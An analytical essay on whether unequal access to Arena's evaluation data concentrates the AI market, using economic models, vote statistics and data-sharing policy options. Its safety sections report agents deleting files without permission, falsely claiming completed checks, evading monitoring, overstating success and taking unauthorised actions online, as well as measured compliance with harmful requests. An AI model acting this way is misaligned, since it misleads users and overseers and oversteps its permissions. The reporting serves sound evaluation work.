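The argument that unequal evaluation data concentrates the industry depends on three claims: large developers get more of the data, the data improves their models or at least their rank, and the better model or rank then brings them customers and investment that others lose, or keeps new developers out. The third claim doesn't follow from the first two, since a developer could improve its model or rank by training on Arena's prompts and still gain no customers. The audit by Singh and colleagues gives good evidence about access and weaker evidence about improvement, but it did not cover sales, funding or the entry of new developers.

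The claim about customers needs its own evidence, as Meta and Anthropic show. Meta, the heaviest private tester, tested 27 private variants before Llama 4, and the version it released entered Arena's ranking in 32nd place. The auditors found no private variants from Anthropic in the same months. Yet *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reports that in early 2025 Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet took more than 80% of paid revenue on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. Anthropic did receive a lot of ordinary Arena traffic, and OpenRouter is only one sales channel, so the contrast doesn't prove that evaluation data is worthless.

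### When a lead in data lasts

In a data feedback loop, more use of a product yields more data, which improves the product and leads to more use. Whether one firm ends up with the whole market depends largely on whether a firm that already has plenty of data still benefits from more.

In the model that Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, built, it always does. Two firms take turns to invest in quality, and customers divide between them according to the difference in quality. Raising quality by an amount x costs a firm

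γx²/2 + αx(1 − D),

where D is its market share in the previous period, γ is the difficulty of improving the product and α is the importance of data. The second term shrinks as D grows, because more customers leave more information about what they want.

Suppose γ is 1, α is 0.5, the leader starts with 60% of the market, and each firm considers only the profit from its current move. The leader's best investment raises its share to 75%. The rival now has less data and higher costs, so it invests less than half as much and brings the leader back only to 69%. The next three moves take the leader's share to 86%, 82% and then 100%. The rival then has no customers and no fresh data, and investing is no longer profitable. If α were zero, the leader's share would alternate between 85% and 60% indefinitely.

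Prüfer and Schottmüller proved that almost any initial difference eventually leads to dominance, after which neither firm has much reason to innovate. Reaching dominance can take a long time, however. With α at 0.05 in the same example, the leader first reaches 100% on its twelfth investment instead of its third, and the rival wins back some customers each time it invests. A new technique or a richer entrant could disrupt the market well before then.

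The result also depends on quality having no upper limit. Prüfer and Schottmüller acknowledge that if there were a limit, the leader would run out of improvements and the smaller firm would catch up, as long as some customers always preferred the smaller firm.

Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, allow for learning that runs out. Two firms compete on price, and each period's customers provide data that adds to the product's value until the firm has nothing more to learn. For each firm, let

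A = (1 − δ)[f(N) + δf(N+1) + δ²f(N+2) + …],

where f(N) is the value that N periods of data add to the product, and δ is the weight of the next period relative to the present one. A is the average value of the firm's data over its future if it keeps every customer, with later periods counting for less. The entrant wins if its product, leaving data aside, is better than the incumbent's by at least the incumbent's A minus its own.

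Suppose the incumbent has five periods of data, the entrant has none, each period adds 10 points of value, and δ is 0.9. The incumbent's data puts it 50 points ahead today, but the entrant rarely has to make up all 50.

| Conditions | How much better the entrant's product must be |
|---|---|
| Learning stops after 5 periods | 13 points |
| Learning stops after 20 periods | 42 points |
| Learning stops after 5 periods, but the entrant gains 15 points from each | It can be 5 points worse |
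| Learning stops after 5 periods, and both products are free | 50 points |

When learning stops early, the entrant knows it will catch up, so it can sell at a loss for a few periods and recover the money later. This requires capital and a price it can cut, so the entrant faces the full 50 points when both products are free. The free versions of popular chatbots resemble that case more than paid access for businesses does.

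The two models also differ on whether concentration is harmful. In Hagiu and Wright's basic version, the winning firm is always the one whose product and learning would create the most value over time. One dominant supplier is therefore not proof that something has gone wrong, though customers may still pay more than they would if that supplier had a stronger rival.

The evidence on Arena data fits diminishing returns better than unlimited learning. In the auditors' training experiment, the first 50,000 Arena examples helped much more than the rest. Arena's users and their prompts also change, so old prompts lose value. Model quality has no known ceiling, but much of it comes from computing power and research rather than from knowing what users ask. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's terms, this suggests a small α and a market that tips slowly.

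### How use can tie a customer to one model

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) studies a feedback loop that forms in other companies that build products on a developer's models. Its economic model has three players: an incumbent developer, a deployer that adapts the incumbent's model for an application such as a coding assistant, and an entrant with a rival model.

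In the first period, the incumbent sets a licence fee and decides how open to be, meaning how much documentation, tooling and access to the model's parameters to provide. The deployer decides how much to invest in adapting the model, and users try the adapted model. The deployer learns from their use how to adapt that family of models more cheaply. In the second period, the entrant arrives, and the deployer either stays with the incumbent or switches.

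Openness makes adaptation cheaper and so encourages use, but some of what the incumbent publishes also helps the deployer adapt the entrant's model. The deployer stays if

kQ ≥ η,

where k is the strength of learning, Q is the amount of first-period use and η is openness. The table applies the formulas to the values in one of the paper's illustrations, in which full openness is 1.5.

| Strength of learning (k) | Incumbent's licence fee | Incumbent's openness | Deployer's choice |
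|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | High | 1.50 | Switches |
| 0.20 | High | 0.33 | Stays |
| 0.25 | Low | 1.29 | Stays |

When learning is weak, the incumbent takes as much profit as it can in the first period and lets the deployer leave. When learning is somewhat stronger, the deployer is worth keeping, so the incumbent restricts openness to make the rival harder to adopt. When learning is stronger still, a low fee leads to so much use that the deployer's own experience keeps it with the incumbent, which can then be fairly open again.

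Xu and colleagues hold the quality of the underlying models fixed, so this loop could concentrate the market without improving any of them. Arena's data plays no part in the loop, because a deployer learns nothing from strangers' prompts on a public website about running a particular model inside its own product.

The strength of such ties in practice is uncertain. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that applications on OpenRouter commonly use several models at once, which suggests weak ties among those buyers. Meta made the parameters of its Llama models widely available through 2025 but did not release those of Muse Spark when it launched that model in 2026. This change resembles the middle row of the table, but Xu and colleagues caution that differences in capability or marketing can produce similar patterns.

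### Competition on a shared leaderboard

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, model any number of developers dividing their investment among capabilities such as mathematics, coding and creative writing. Each developer's payoff is its average win rate against the others, weighted by capability, minus what it spends. In every period, all developers add to their past investments, considering only that period's payoff.

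Developers with similar technology tend to build similar models, while those with lasting strengths in different areas can remain distinct. Overall performance converges if returns to investment fall and trailing developers keep closing a share of the gap.

Suppose capability is 100 times the natural logarithm of total investment, and two developers have invested 10 and 5. The gap between them is 69 points. If each invests 5 more, the gap falls to 41, and after another 5 each it falls to 29. If each instead doubles its original total, the gap stays at 69. Diminishing returns therefore help the smaller developer catch up only if the larger one's total investment grows by a smaller percentage, so a developer with enough capital can keep its lead even when its data isn't enough to preserve it.

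The model leaves out the critics' mechanism. In it, a higher rank does not bring a developer more prompts, and what the developer learns from being tested does not make its next investment cheaper. The model's convergence result therefore cannot show that unequal evaluation data is harmless.

Raman and colleagues found that between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between Arena's leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%. The gaps to the 20th and 50th models shrank by 61% and 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader also grew by a factor of 2.4, so the narrowing was not only due to the leading companies releasing more models. The paper also followed 12 developers across releases. When a developer was 10 points further behind the best rival in a category, its next model gained 4.8 more points in that category.

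If the advantage from evaluation data had compounded strongly over those two years, the gaps should have widened. Instead they narrowed, though they might have narrowed faster with equal access. Part of the narrowing could also come from how the gaps are measured, since voters may find it harder to choose between two good answers than between a good one and a poor one. Raman and colleagues do not claim that competition on leaderboards caused the convergence.

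### Feedback from products

A developer with a popular product has a much larger source of data than Arena. Arena had collected 82 million votes by June 2026, according to Sacra's *Arena owns model feedback loop*, compared with about 3 million in its first two years. If the two counts are comparable, it received an average of nearly 190,000 votes a day after those two years, spread across all the developers on the site.

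*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied CodeBuddy, a coding assistant with about 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud. Each user sent an average of 273 requests a day, or about 2.7 million in all. A request to complete a line of code contains less information than a vote on two long answers, but the user then writes the code that was actually needed, and the company can train on it.

Tencent used 50,000 such examples for its main training runs. Over five months, the share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among users outside the company, it rose from 25.0% to 37.6%, so the model had learned more than the habits of Tencent's own programmers.

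Dong and colleagues describe this feedback as a "strategic moat" that will attract users and bring in still more data. They found that the product improved with use, but did not report whether it then gained users. The main improvement also came without increasing the number of examples, as the team got better at selecting and cleaning them. In a separate test on Python code, scores mostly rose as the number of examples increased to 200,000.

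The experiment suggests that entrants as well as incumbents could collect enough data. Fifty thousand examples is less than 2% of one day's requests from 10,000 users. A start-up with a few thousand regular users could collect that many in weeks, even if it had to discard most of its data. But a small developer lacks those first few thousand users, and a company that already has an office suite or a search engine can find them more easily.

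Product feedback can also discourage customers from leaving, which leaderboard data cannot do. Hagiu and Wright distinguish between learning from all customers together and learning about each customer separately. An assistant that learns one person's habits becomes harder for that person to leave, whereas Arena's votes contain no information about a developer's individual customers. Even so, Hagiu and Wright judge in *Data-enabled learning* that network effects from data are usually weaker, and less likely to lock customers in, than ordinary network effects such as those of a telephone system.

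### Whether rank brings customers

No study in this literature has measured how much a higher rank increases adoption or funding independently of model quality. Raman and colleagues matched OpenRouter traffic to Arena scores where they could, and found that models within 150 points of Arena's leader handled 70% of the matched traffic. But better models would attract both votes and customers even if no buyer looked at the ranking.

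Seven of the eight computer scientists interviewed for *The Trust Paradox* relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues and other contacts when choosing which AI to use, and five had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the interviews. One estimated that recommendations determined 90% of their use. The interviewees were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers recruited through one Canadian university, not people who buy AI for a company. Their contacts may also have looked at leaderboards, so rank could still have influenced the interviewees' choices indirectly.

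Customers respond strongly to capability. Zhang and colleagues combined OpenRouter sales with independent test results and estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in capability multiplies a model's share of use by about 15. If evaluation data really improves capability, even a small improvement could lead many customers to switch models.

### Turnover and entry

A few models hold most of the market on OpenRouter at any given time, but they lose share quickly. In a typical week between February 2024 and October 2026, the ten largest model versions took 88% of paid revenue. A leading version lost half its share within 12 weeks of its launch period and about 96% within a year. Zhang and colleagues attribute around four-fifths of the loss to newer versions from other companies, or about two-thirds if a leading version is defined more narrowly.

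A company can keep its place for some time after one of its models has faded, because it carries its methods and staff into the next model. But by the same paper's estimates, that accumulated capability loses 40% to 50% of its value each year, so the company has to keep investing.

Use has also spread across more companies. Raman and colleagues calculated the effective number of developers, which is one divided by the sum of the squared market shares. Ten developers with equal shares give 10, while two with shares of 80% and 20% give about 1.5. Between January 2025 and August 2026, this number rose 2.7-fold on OpenRouter. The starting date makes the trend look somewhat stronger, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone handled 47% of the site's traffic in February 2025.

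DeepSeek and Moonshot, two Chinese developers of open-weight models, gained ground in this period with no known advantage in Arena data. The audit found that most of that data went to four American companies. In January 2025, DeepSeek released models at about a tenth of its competitors' prices. The investor Tomasz Tunguz reports that DeepSeek led open models on OpenRouter early on, and that MiniMax and Moonshot's Kimi took the lead in late 2025 and early 2026. Later releases from Xiaomi, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek itself changed the order again. Xu and colleagues cite a count showing that other developers had published more than 150,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models by August 2026.

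These cases show that developers can enter the industry without large amounts of Arena data, but entry may still be difficult. The new developers include Tencent and Alibaba, two of China's largest companies, and Tunguz notes that open models still account for only a fraction of total use.

Money is a more obvious barrier. One training run for a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The four largest American cloud companies planned about $325 billion of capital spending for 2025, and forecasts for 2026 exceeded $500 billion. Fine-tuning on 50,000 prompts is cheap by comparison.

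Most of the evidence on turnover comes from OpenRouter, where a buyer can change supplier by editing one line of text. The site's data does not include large companies with negotiated contracts or people who use an assistant built into their phone or office software. Zhang and colleagues expect businesses that have already tested and integrated a model to switch more slowly. Distribution and lock-in probably matter most in those markets, which the available figures cover least.

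### How much evaluation data could explain

The effect on customers has two parts. Data can improve a model, and customers respond to the improvement. Rank can also attract customers by itself, even when it reflects luck. In short,

customers gained = (capability gained from data × customers gained per unit of capability) + customers gained from rank alone.

The only available estimate is of how many customers a model gains as its capability rises. Nobody has measured how much evaluation data improves capability, but suppose it raised a model's capability by a tenth of a standard deviation. By Zhang and colleagues' estimate, the model's use would rise by about 32% relative to its competitors, and a model with 20% of the market would reach about 25%. That gain is valuable, but it would offset only about four weeks of decline, because a leading version loses about 7% of its share every week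 as rivals release better ones.

A developer that got the same help with every new model could stay about a month ahead of where it would otherwise be. The lead would grow only if each round of data helped more than the last, but the diminishing returns in the auditors' experiment suggest the opposite. Leaderboard data could therefore help decide which of several well-funded companies is in front in a given month, but it probably doesn't explain why so few companies can compete at that level. Product feedback could explain more, especially in consumer software, but evaluators don't control it.

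A model's first public score contains random error, which becomes visible once many more votes have come in. Researchers could use this error to measure the effect of rank alone, by comparing models with the same settled score and checking whether those that first scored too high gained more users in the following weeks. They should compare models from the same developer, because private testing selects for lucky scores. With 300 models and a typical error of six points, the study could detect a change in use of about 18% for each six points of error, if other causes typically moved use by a factor of about 2.7 in either direction. The same method would work for funding, though with far fewer cases.

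Measuring how the data affects capability would require Arena's help. For each developer, Arena could pick several languages at random and show that developer's models twice as often for prompts in those languages. If the developer's next model improved more on tests outside Arena in the chosen languages than in the others, the extra prompts would be the likely cause. Repeating this over several releases would show whether the gain grows, stays the same or fades.

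## What unequal access does to the measured capability and safety of smaller developers

A public score is one of the few ways a developer without many customers can show that its model is good. Unequal access can make that score less reliable even if nobody trains on Arena's data. A model that appears in few battles gets a less precise score, and a model that Arena retires keeps a score based on old prompts.

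### Fewer votes, wider margins

When two models are about evenly matched, the margin of error on a score falls from about 21 Arena points either way after 1,000 votes to about 7 after 10,000.

The effect on a claimed rank depends on how close the neighbouring models' scores are. Arena's top 20 models were about 3 points apart on average, according to figures from Hays and colleagues. The table shows where a model listed tenth might really belong if the models were evenly spaced and every other score were exact.

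| Votes | Margin of error | Possible rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±21 points | 3rd to 17th |
| 3,000 | ±12 points | 6th to 14th |
| 10,000 | ±7 points | 8th to 12th |

If a small developer's model has few votes, more votes for its rival do little to show which model is better. Suppose the small developer's model is 15 points ahead of a large company's. If the small developer's model has 1,000 votes and the large company's has 10,000, the margin of error on the difference is about 22 points, so the lead could be due to chance. Even if the large company's score were exact, the margin would still be 21 points. With 10,000 votes for each model, the margin would be about 10 points, and the lead would be convincing.

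These errors are as likely to help a small developer as to hurt it, so on average they do not lower its models' rank. But they make that rank hard to defend, whether good or bad. They also limit what the developer can learn from the test, because it would need about 9,000 votes for each of two versions of a model before a 10-point improvement exceeded the margin of error.

When Arena collected about 4,000 votes a day, the time a model needed to reach 10,000 votes depended heavily on its sampling rate. At the highest rates in the audit, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 would have taken about a week and Allen AI's Tülu 3 8B more than ten weeks. Arena now gets many more votes, and at the later average of nearly 190,000 a day, even Tülu's rate would yield 10,000 within two days. But Arena spreads those votes over many rankings, and they are still scarce in the specialised ones, where Hays and colleagues found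 fewer than 30 votes for the average pair of models.

Newer rankings also have gaps. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) uses 1,064,228 sessions in which AI agents worked on users' tasks, or about 15,400 for each of its 69 entries. Ten entries had too few sessions with a measured cost to appear on its chart of performance against price. None of the ten came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. They included models from Mistral, Moonshot and the start-up Thinking Machines, but also two from Meta and one from Nvidia, so developer size only partly explains their absence. The chart uses costs from the previous 14 days, so it may also leave out models that are very new or that few people still use.

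### When prompts change after a model retires

Singh and colleagues simulated the effect of retiring a model, using four imaginary models, A to D, and two kinds of task. They set each pair's chances of winning separately for each task. Model B, for example, beat D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. Most of the early battles used the first task, and the mix then shifted towards the second. They ran the simulation once with all four models throughout and once with D retiring halfway.

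Retiring D moved D and A down the ranking and B and C up, compared with the version without retirement. A, B and C were still active, so retiring one model distorted the scores of the others.

A simplified version with only B and D shows why. Suppose they meet equally often in each half, and each half uses only one kind of task. If D stays, B wins 55% of all their battles and leads by about 35 points. If D retires after the first half, B has won 90% of their recorded battles and leads by about 382 points, even though D would be about 241 points ahead on the task users now prefer.

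Singh and colleagues treat the ranking without retirement as the true one, but that ranking weights old and new prompts equally. In the simplified example, B would still rank ahead of D even though D now wins four battles out of five. Someone choosing a model today would learn more from recent votes alone, and D could receive those only if it stayed on the site.

The simulation proves that retirement can distort scores, but it gives little evidence of how much retirement has distorted Arena's. A fall from 90% to 20% is extreme. Each of the other models also had only three opponents, including D. On a site with hundreds of models, retiring one usually has little effect on another model's score.

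A more realistic example is the rise in the share of non-English prompts from 23.9% to 43.5%. Suppose B beats D in 60% of English battles and 40% of the others. B would lead by about 36 points with the early mix of prompts and 9 with the later one. If D had been retired early, its record would place it 27 points too far behind B, a larger error than the margin after 1,000 votes.

Retirement can also leave a model's score too high. A model that was good only in English and retired in 2023 may have a higher score than it could earn today. Retirement would leave small developers' scores systematically too low only if their models were unusually good at the kinds of prompts that have become more common. That is plausible for a lab that specialises in languages other than English, but the auditors did not check it with real battles. Chen and colleagues found that the stronger model's share of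 decisive votes showed no trend in 2024, which suggests that the average effect is small, though individual models could still gain or lose.

Arena's reweighting corrects for how often two models were compared, but it does not solve this problem because it cannot supply votes on prompts that a retired model never answered.

In another simulation, the auditors assigned seven models strengths from 1000 to 1450 and had them play 2,000 battles. When every model could meet every other, the calculated ranking matched the true one. When the auditors restricted the pairings enough to break up the network of comparisons, the four weakest models were ranked incorrectly, while the top three kept their places. The auditors warned that retiring models could break up Arena's network too, but they did not show that this had happened.

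### How many models Arena retired

The audit's retirement rates were 80% for proprietary models, 87.8% for open-weight models and 89% for fully open-source models. The difference is clearer in the share still active in spring 2025, which was one in five for proprietary models, about one in eight for open-weight models and about one in nine for fully open-source models. About 24 proprietary models and 14 open ones remained.

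Singh and colleagues say that Arena retired 205 of its 243 public models without notice, in addition to the 47 that its code listed as retired. Those figures add up to 252, more than the number of public models, so the two groups must overlap. The three retirement rates also imply about 205 retired models in total. If all 47 listed models are among the 205, Arena retired about 158 without notice.

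The lower number, 158, also fits the paper's statement that 64% of the silently retired models were open. If the total were 205, 64% would be 131 models, but the site had only 124 open ones. Even 158 is more than three times the number Arena had listed, and Arena has since published a full list.

The rates do not show that Arena treated open models unfairly, because the auditors did not compare models of the same age and strength. But retirement can hurt a small developer more. Under its April 2026 policy, Arena can retire a model when there is a newer one in the same series, and a company with a newer model still has a current score and a supply of prompts. Arena can also retire a model when several companies offer better ones at a lower price. A lab that loses its only model for that reason loses both its current score and its supply of prompts.

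### An image model trained on Arena's votes

A small developer may also rank lower because it had less data about what voters like. In October 2026, Arena described a training method that combines people's preferences with rewards for meeting explicit criteria. After this training on 5 million Arena votes, FLUX.2-dev, an image generator from the start-up Black Forest Labs, reached second place on Arena's live ranking. Another image model, Ideogram 4, rose above every open-source model on the list after training with the same method.

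This result is better evidence than the auditors' experiment that Arena's data can raise a model's rank, because it came from the live ranking instead of a fixed test with an AI judge. The criteria also guided the training, so the improvement cannot be credited to the votes alone. The result also does not show whether people outside Arena would prefer the new images. Still, a smaller company's model came close to the top once it had enough preference data, and a start-up working alone can use only the votes that Arena publishes or shares with it.

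### What the Alignment Index counts

Singh and colleagues studied battles and scores, not safety, so any link between unequal access and the measured safety of small developers' models is an inference from how safety tests work and which models they cover.

Arena began publishing safety rankings in October 2026 with the Alignment Index, which is based on how AI agents behave while they work for real users. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes three kinds of failure that the index covers. An agent may do things the user did not ask for, attribute statements or facts to the wrong source, or claim to have finished a task when it has not, which Arena calls "deceptive completion".

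At launch, the index covered 27 models and 90,000 sessions. Arena named OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7 among the highest-scoring models, and found that alignment was improving from one generation to the next. It also found that leading models still deleted files without permission and claimed to have made checks they had never performed. IT之家 reported an initial ranking with several OpenAI models near the top, Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth. All these models come from large or very well-funded companies.

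Arena's launch summary gives the total number of sessions but not the number for each model. An even split would give each model about 3,300, which is enough to detect fairly rare failures. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in 1.9% of the sessions it examined, and of agents overstating their success in 1.8%. With 3,300 sessions per model, a model that failed in 1.9% of them would be clearly distinguishable from one that failed twice as often, but with 300 per model, chance could explain the difference.

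Arena's own choice or the cost of checking sessions probably limits their number more than a shortage of users does. Arena recorded 128,244 agent sessions in one week, so it could have collected 90,000 in about five days. It could therefore give less popular models more sessions if it wanted equally precise scores for all models.

Equal numbers would not be enough if the models did different work. Only 41.1% of that week's sessions involved running commands on a computer, and an agent that never runs commands has few chances to delete a file. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* warns that its comparisons between models are unreliable because each model worked on a different, non-random set of tasks. Arena describes its agent scores as causal, meaning they are supposed to isolate the model's own effect. Random assignment of models to tasks would support that description, but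 scores based on sessions in which users chose the model would have the same weakness as the study's comparisons.

### Low scores and lack of preparation

A small developer's model might do badly on a safety test because the developer knew less about the test than its rivals did. How much this matters depends on whether the questions are public. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that rewards models for refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which tests whether refusals hold up against common tricks. Any developer can practise on the public evaluations, so a large company's advantage on them comes from more staff and computing power rather than better access.

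Private test questions reduce the benefit of practice. Gray Swan, an AI security company, keeps the questions in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* private so that they stay out of training data. It has tested 54 models on how well they resist attempts to get help with chemical or biological weapons. A large developer could still prepare better by studying similar attacks, but it could not memorise the questions.

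*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported large differences in how leading models behave as agents, with open-weight models faring worst. But some open-weight models come from large developers, including Meta, Google and Alibaba. The developer of a proprietary model can also put filters around it on its own servers, while anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them. A gap between open-weight and proprietary models could therefore come from a lack of filters or less safety training, even if their developers had equal access to evaluation data.

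Access appears to be a minor factor in Arena's first agent safety ranking, published on 3 December 2026. 凤凰网's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026), another Chinese news report, explains that Arena selected 735 harmful requests involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy from 180,000 real conversations. Arena gave each request five times to 15 open-weight models in an isolated environment with no internet connection, and AI graders judged whether the model had helped.

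The models complied in about 15% of runs on average, with rates ranging from 3.6% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash. Each model had the same 3,675 runs, so uneven sample sizes cannot explain the gap. Differences in access are also unlikely to explain a twelvefold range, since all the models are open-weight. How each company trained its model probably mattered much more.

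Access could still have had some effect, because the requests came from Arena's users. A developer that had received a lot of Arena traffic would have seen similar requests and could have trained its model to refuse them. Arena could measure this advantage by letting a developer train its next model on half of the 735 requests, then testing that model on the other half.

### Good scores and light testing

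A model can also look safer than it is because nobody has tested it thoroughly. In the same Arena experiment, a single attempt at a harmful request succeeded about 15% of the time, but 28.8% of requests succeeded at least once in five attempts. For M3.1 Flash, the share rose from 44.2% to 68.3%. An evaluator that tried each request only once would have missed about half of the requests that the average model would carry out for a user who tried five times.

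If the five attempts had been independent, with the same chance of success for every request, about 56% of requests would have succeeded at least once. The actual share was lower because the models refused some requests every time and accepted others easily. 凤凰网 reports average compliance of 18.9% for fraud and 11.6% for cyberattacks, so a test of only cyberattacks would also have made the models look safer.

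Measured safety also depends on what the evaluator examines. In 29.5% of cases, a model used a tool before refusing. An evaluator that read only the final answer would have counted these as ordinary refusals. Models that began by using a tool went on to comply 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those that began with a written reply.

Rare failures are the easiest to miss. Suppose an agent deletes a user's files without permission in one session out of 1,000. The chance of this happening at least once is 96% in 3,300 sessions, but only 26% in 300. A developer with data from only 300 sessions would probably have a clean record, even if its model were as dangerous as one tested in 3,300. Publishing a margin of error would correct the impression that its model is safer, because 300 sessions without a failure are consistent with a true rate as high as 1%.

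The closest scrutiny often falls on the largest developers. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge. Agents using models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions on the open internet, and the institute reported "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours". Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for most of them.

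A small developer's model that has never been tested this way has no comparable incident on its record. The model may be safer, it may not be capable enough to do the same things, or it may behave just as badly when someone tests it. Testing the two large companies' models does not show which of these is true. The claim that small developers benefit from a lack of scrutiny is therefore plausible but unproven, and checking it would require equally thorough tests of their models.

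### Models without a safety score

Many models have no score on a given safety test. FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested four models to see how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testers' attempts, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for less than $300. A developer's size and money evidently do not guarantee strong safeguards, but the test included no small developer for comparison.

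| Test | What it measures | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, Alignment Index | Agents' failures while working for real users | 27 at launch |
| 凤凰网, on Arena's agent safety ranking | Compliance with harmful requests | 15, all open-weight |
| Gray Swan, misuse tests | Resistance to requests for help with chemical or biological weapons | 54 |
| Gray Swan, reward hacking test | How often agents cheat on ordinary tasks | 20 |
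| *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* | Cost of getting past a model's safeguards | 4 |

Coverage tends to be narrower for tests that take more work. Gray Swan has published reports on 78 models but has tested only 20 for reward hacking, which requires running agents through 25 scenarios. Some of the others may have been left out because they are old, not because they come from small developers. FAR.AI's test takes even more work, because its researchers have to keep attacking a model until they can reliably get past its safeguards.

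Sometimes large developers are the ones without scores. Arena's agent safety ranking includes no closed models such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, so readers cannot use it to tell whether 15% compliance is high or low compared with those models. Arena plans to test closed models with the same method.

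## Whether data-sharing rules would level the field

Small developers could learn more from evaluations if a rule required evaluators to share the data they collect. The European Commission and a US court have already ordered Google to share search data with competitors for a similar reason. Unlike shared search data, however, shared evaluation data would let every developer prepare for the test by studying its prompts and votes.

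### What each rule would give a small developer

| Rule | What a small developer would gain | What a large developer would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Public release of prompts and votes | The same records as everyone else | Its private scores, and more staff and computing power to use the data |
| Equal quota of battles for every tested model | A score as precise as any other | More prompts and scores, if it tests more models |
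| Access for a fee, on fair terms | The records, if it qualifies and can pay | Immediate access to prompts that reach its own servers |
| Delayed release | Older records | The newest prompts |
| Compulsory disclosure of private tests | A way to judge rivals' scores, but nothing to train on | All its prompts |

An equal quota for every model would give more data to developers with more models. At 3,000 battles per model, a developer with one model would receive 3,000 prompts, and one with 27 variants would receive up to 81,000. An equal quota for every developer would close that gap, but each of the 42 developers in the audit would get only 2.4% of the data, which Google would have had to divide among 15 public models.

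Releasing the data publicly would most help developers that have no test traffic, but it would help the largest developers too. A full release would give even Google and OpenAI the prompts that went only to other companies' models, along with votes on their rivals' answers. An evaluator could avoid this by sharing the data only with developers below a certain size.

Disclosing private tests would help readers more than it would help anyone train a model. If readers knew that a new model was the best of 27 variants, they could allow for 10 to 20 points of luck in its first score.

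### Why equal access can spoil a test

Suppose three developers have equally good models, and one gains 13 points by training on Arena's prompts. If Arena publishes the prompts and a second developer trains on them too, those two are level again. The third developer, which spent the time improving its model for hospitals, is now behind two rivals instead of one. Sharing the prompts has removed an unfair gap between the first two developers but made the ranking a worse guide for hospitals.

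This might be acceptable if every developer trained on the same data, because differences in score would then not come from unequal access. But the ranking would still show which model was best at Arena's tasks after training on them, and developers would have to do that training to keep their place.

A delay before release would limit the practice. Its effect depends on how quickly old prompts lose their value, which can be roughly measured by how often they recur. An otherwise evenly matched model that wins 70% of its battles on the 9% of prompts that recur the next month gains about 12.5 Arena points. The table assumes that recurrence halves with every three months of extra delay, and compares a small developer that relies on published prompts with a large one that already has last month's prompts.

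| Extra delay | Prompts the small developer would recognise | Its gain | Large developer's remaining lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 12.5 points | 0 |
| Three months | 4.5% | 6.3 points | 6.3 points |
| Six months | 2.3% | 3.1 points | 9.4 points |
| No release | 0% | 0 | 12.5 points |

The halving rate is an assumption, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. A delay makes it harder for developers who wait for the release to overfit to the test, so it also preserves the lead of developers who receive the prompts on their own servers. To treat both groups alike, Arena would have to bar developers by contract from training on the prompts they receive during testing until it had published them.

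Counting how often prompts recur understates how useful old prompts are, because users' interests and tastes last longer than their exact words. But very old prompts can mislead a developer, because the mix of languages changes.

Another option is to publish half the prompts, chosen at random, and calculate scores from votes on the unpublished half. This would widen the margin of error on a model with 1,000 votes from about 21 points to 30. Popular prompts would also turn up in both halves, so Arena would still have to exclude unpublished prompts that closely match published ones.

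Arena would lose less precision if it published all of the past months' prompts and scored models only on new prompts with no close match among them. If 9% of prompts had a match, the margin of error would grow from 21 points to 22. Arena could also use the excluded prompts to look for memorisation. With 10,000 votes, about 900 of them on matched prompts, it could detect a gap of four percentage points between a model's win rates on matched and unmatched prompts. It would have to compare that gap with other models' gaps, since repeated prompts may be easier for some models even without memorisation.

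Under either design, developers could still tune a model to the tastes of Arena's voters, which are the same whether the prompts are sealed or published. A developer that hosts its own model could also still see the prompts sent to it.

### What Arena publishes

Arena's April 2026 policy doesn't specify the size or date of its public data releases. In its FAQ, Arena describes the public data as a portion of its votes, with the prompt, the result and the names of the two models. It says it doesn't release full conversation logs, but in another answer it says it openly shares conversations in research datasets. Some earlier releases included full logs.

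The audit by Singh and colleagues relied on two public datasets. One, arena-human-preference-100k, contains about 106,000 battles with their text, and the other contains 1.9 million battles without prompts. Together they cover April 2023 to January 2025, so their newest votes are now 22 months old. Researchers have also used an early sample of 33,000 conversations, and Yang and Chen's 2026 study used 135,632 public battles.

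If none of these sets overlap, they contain about 2.2 million battles, under 3% of the 82 million votes Arena had collected by June 2026. The three smaller sets make up about 0.3% of those votes, and another release of the same size would barely raise the published share. Arena used to publish a much larger share of its votes. The 1.9 million battles were nearly two-thirds of the votes from its first two years.

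Judging by the auditors' training experiment, the public data is probably enough to get a small developer started. But it lacks recent prompts, which large developers receive as soon as users type them.

### Google's search data in the European Union

The closest legal precedents concern search engines. A record of what people searched for and which results they clicked resembles Arena's record of prompts and votes.

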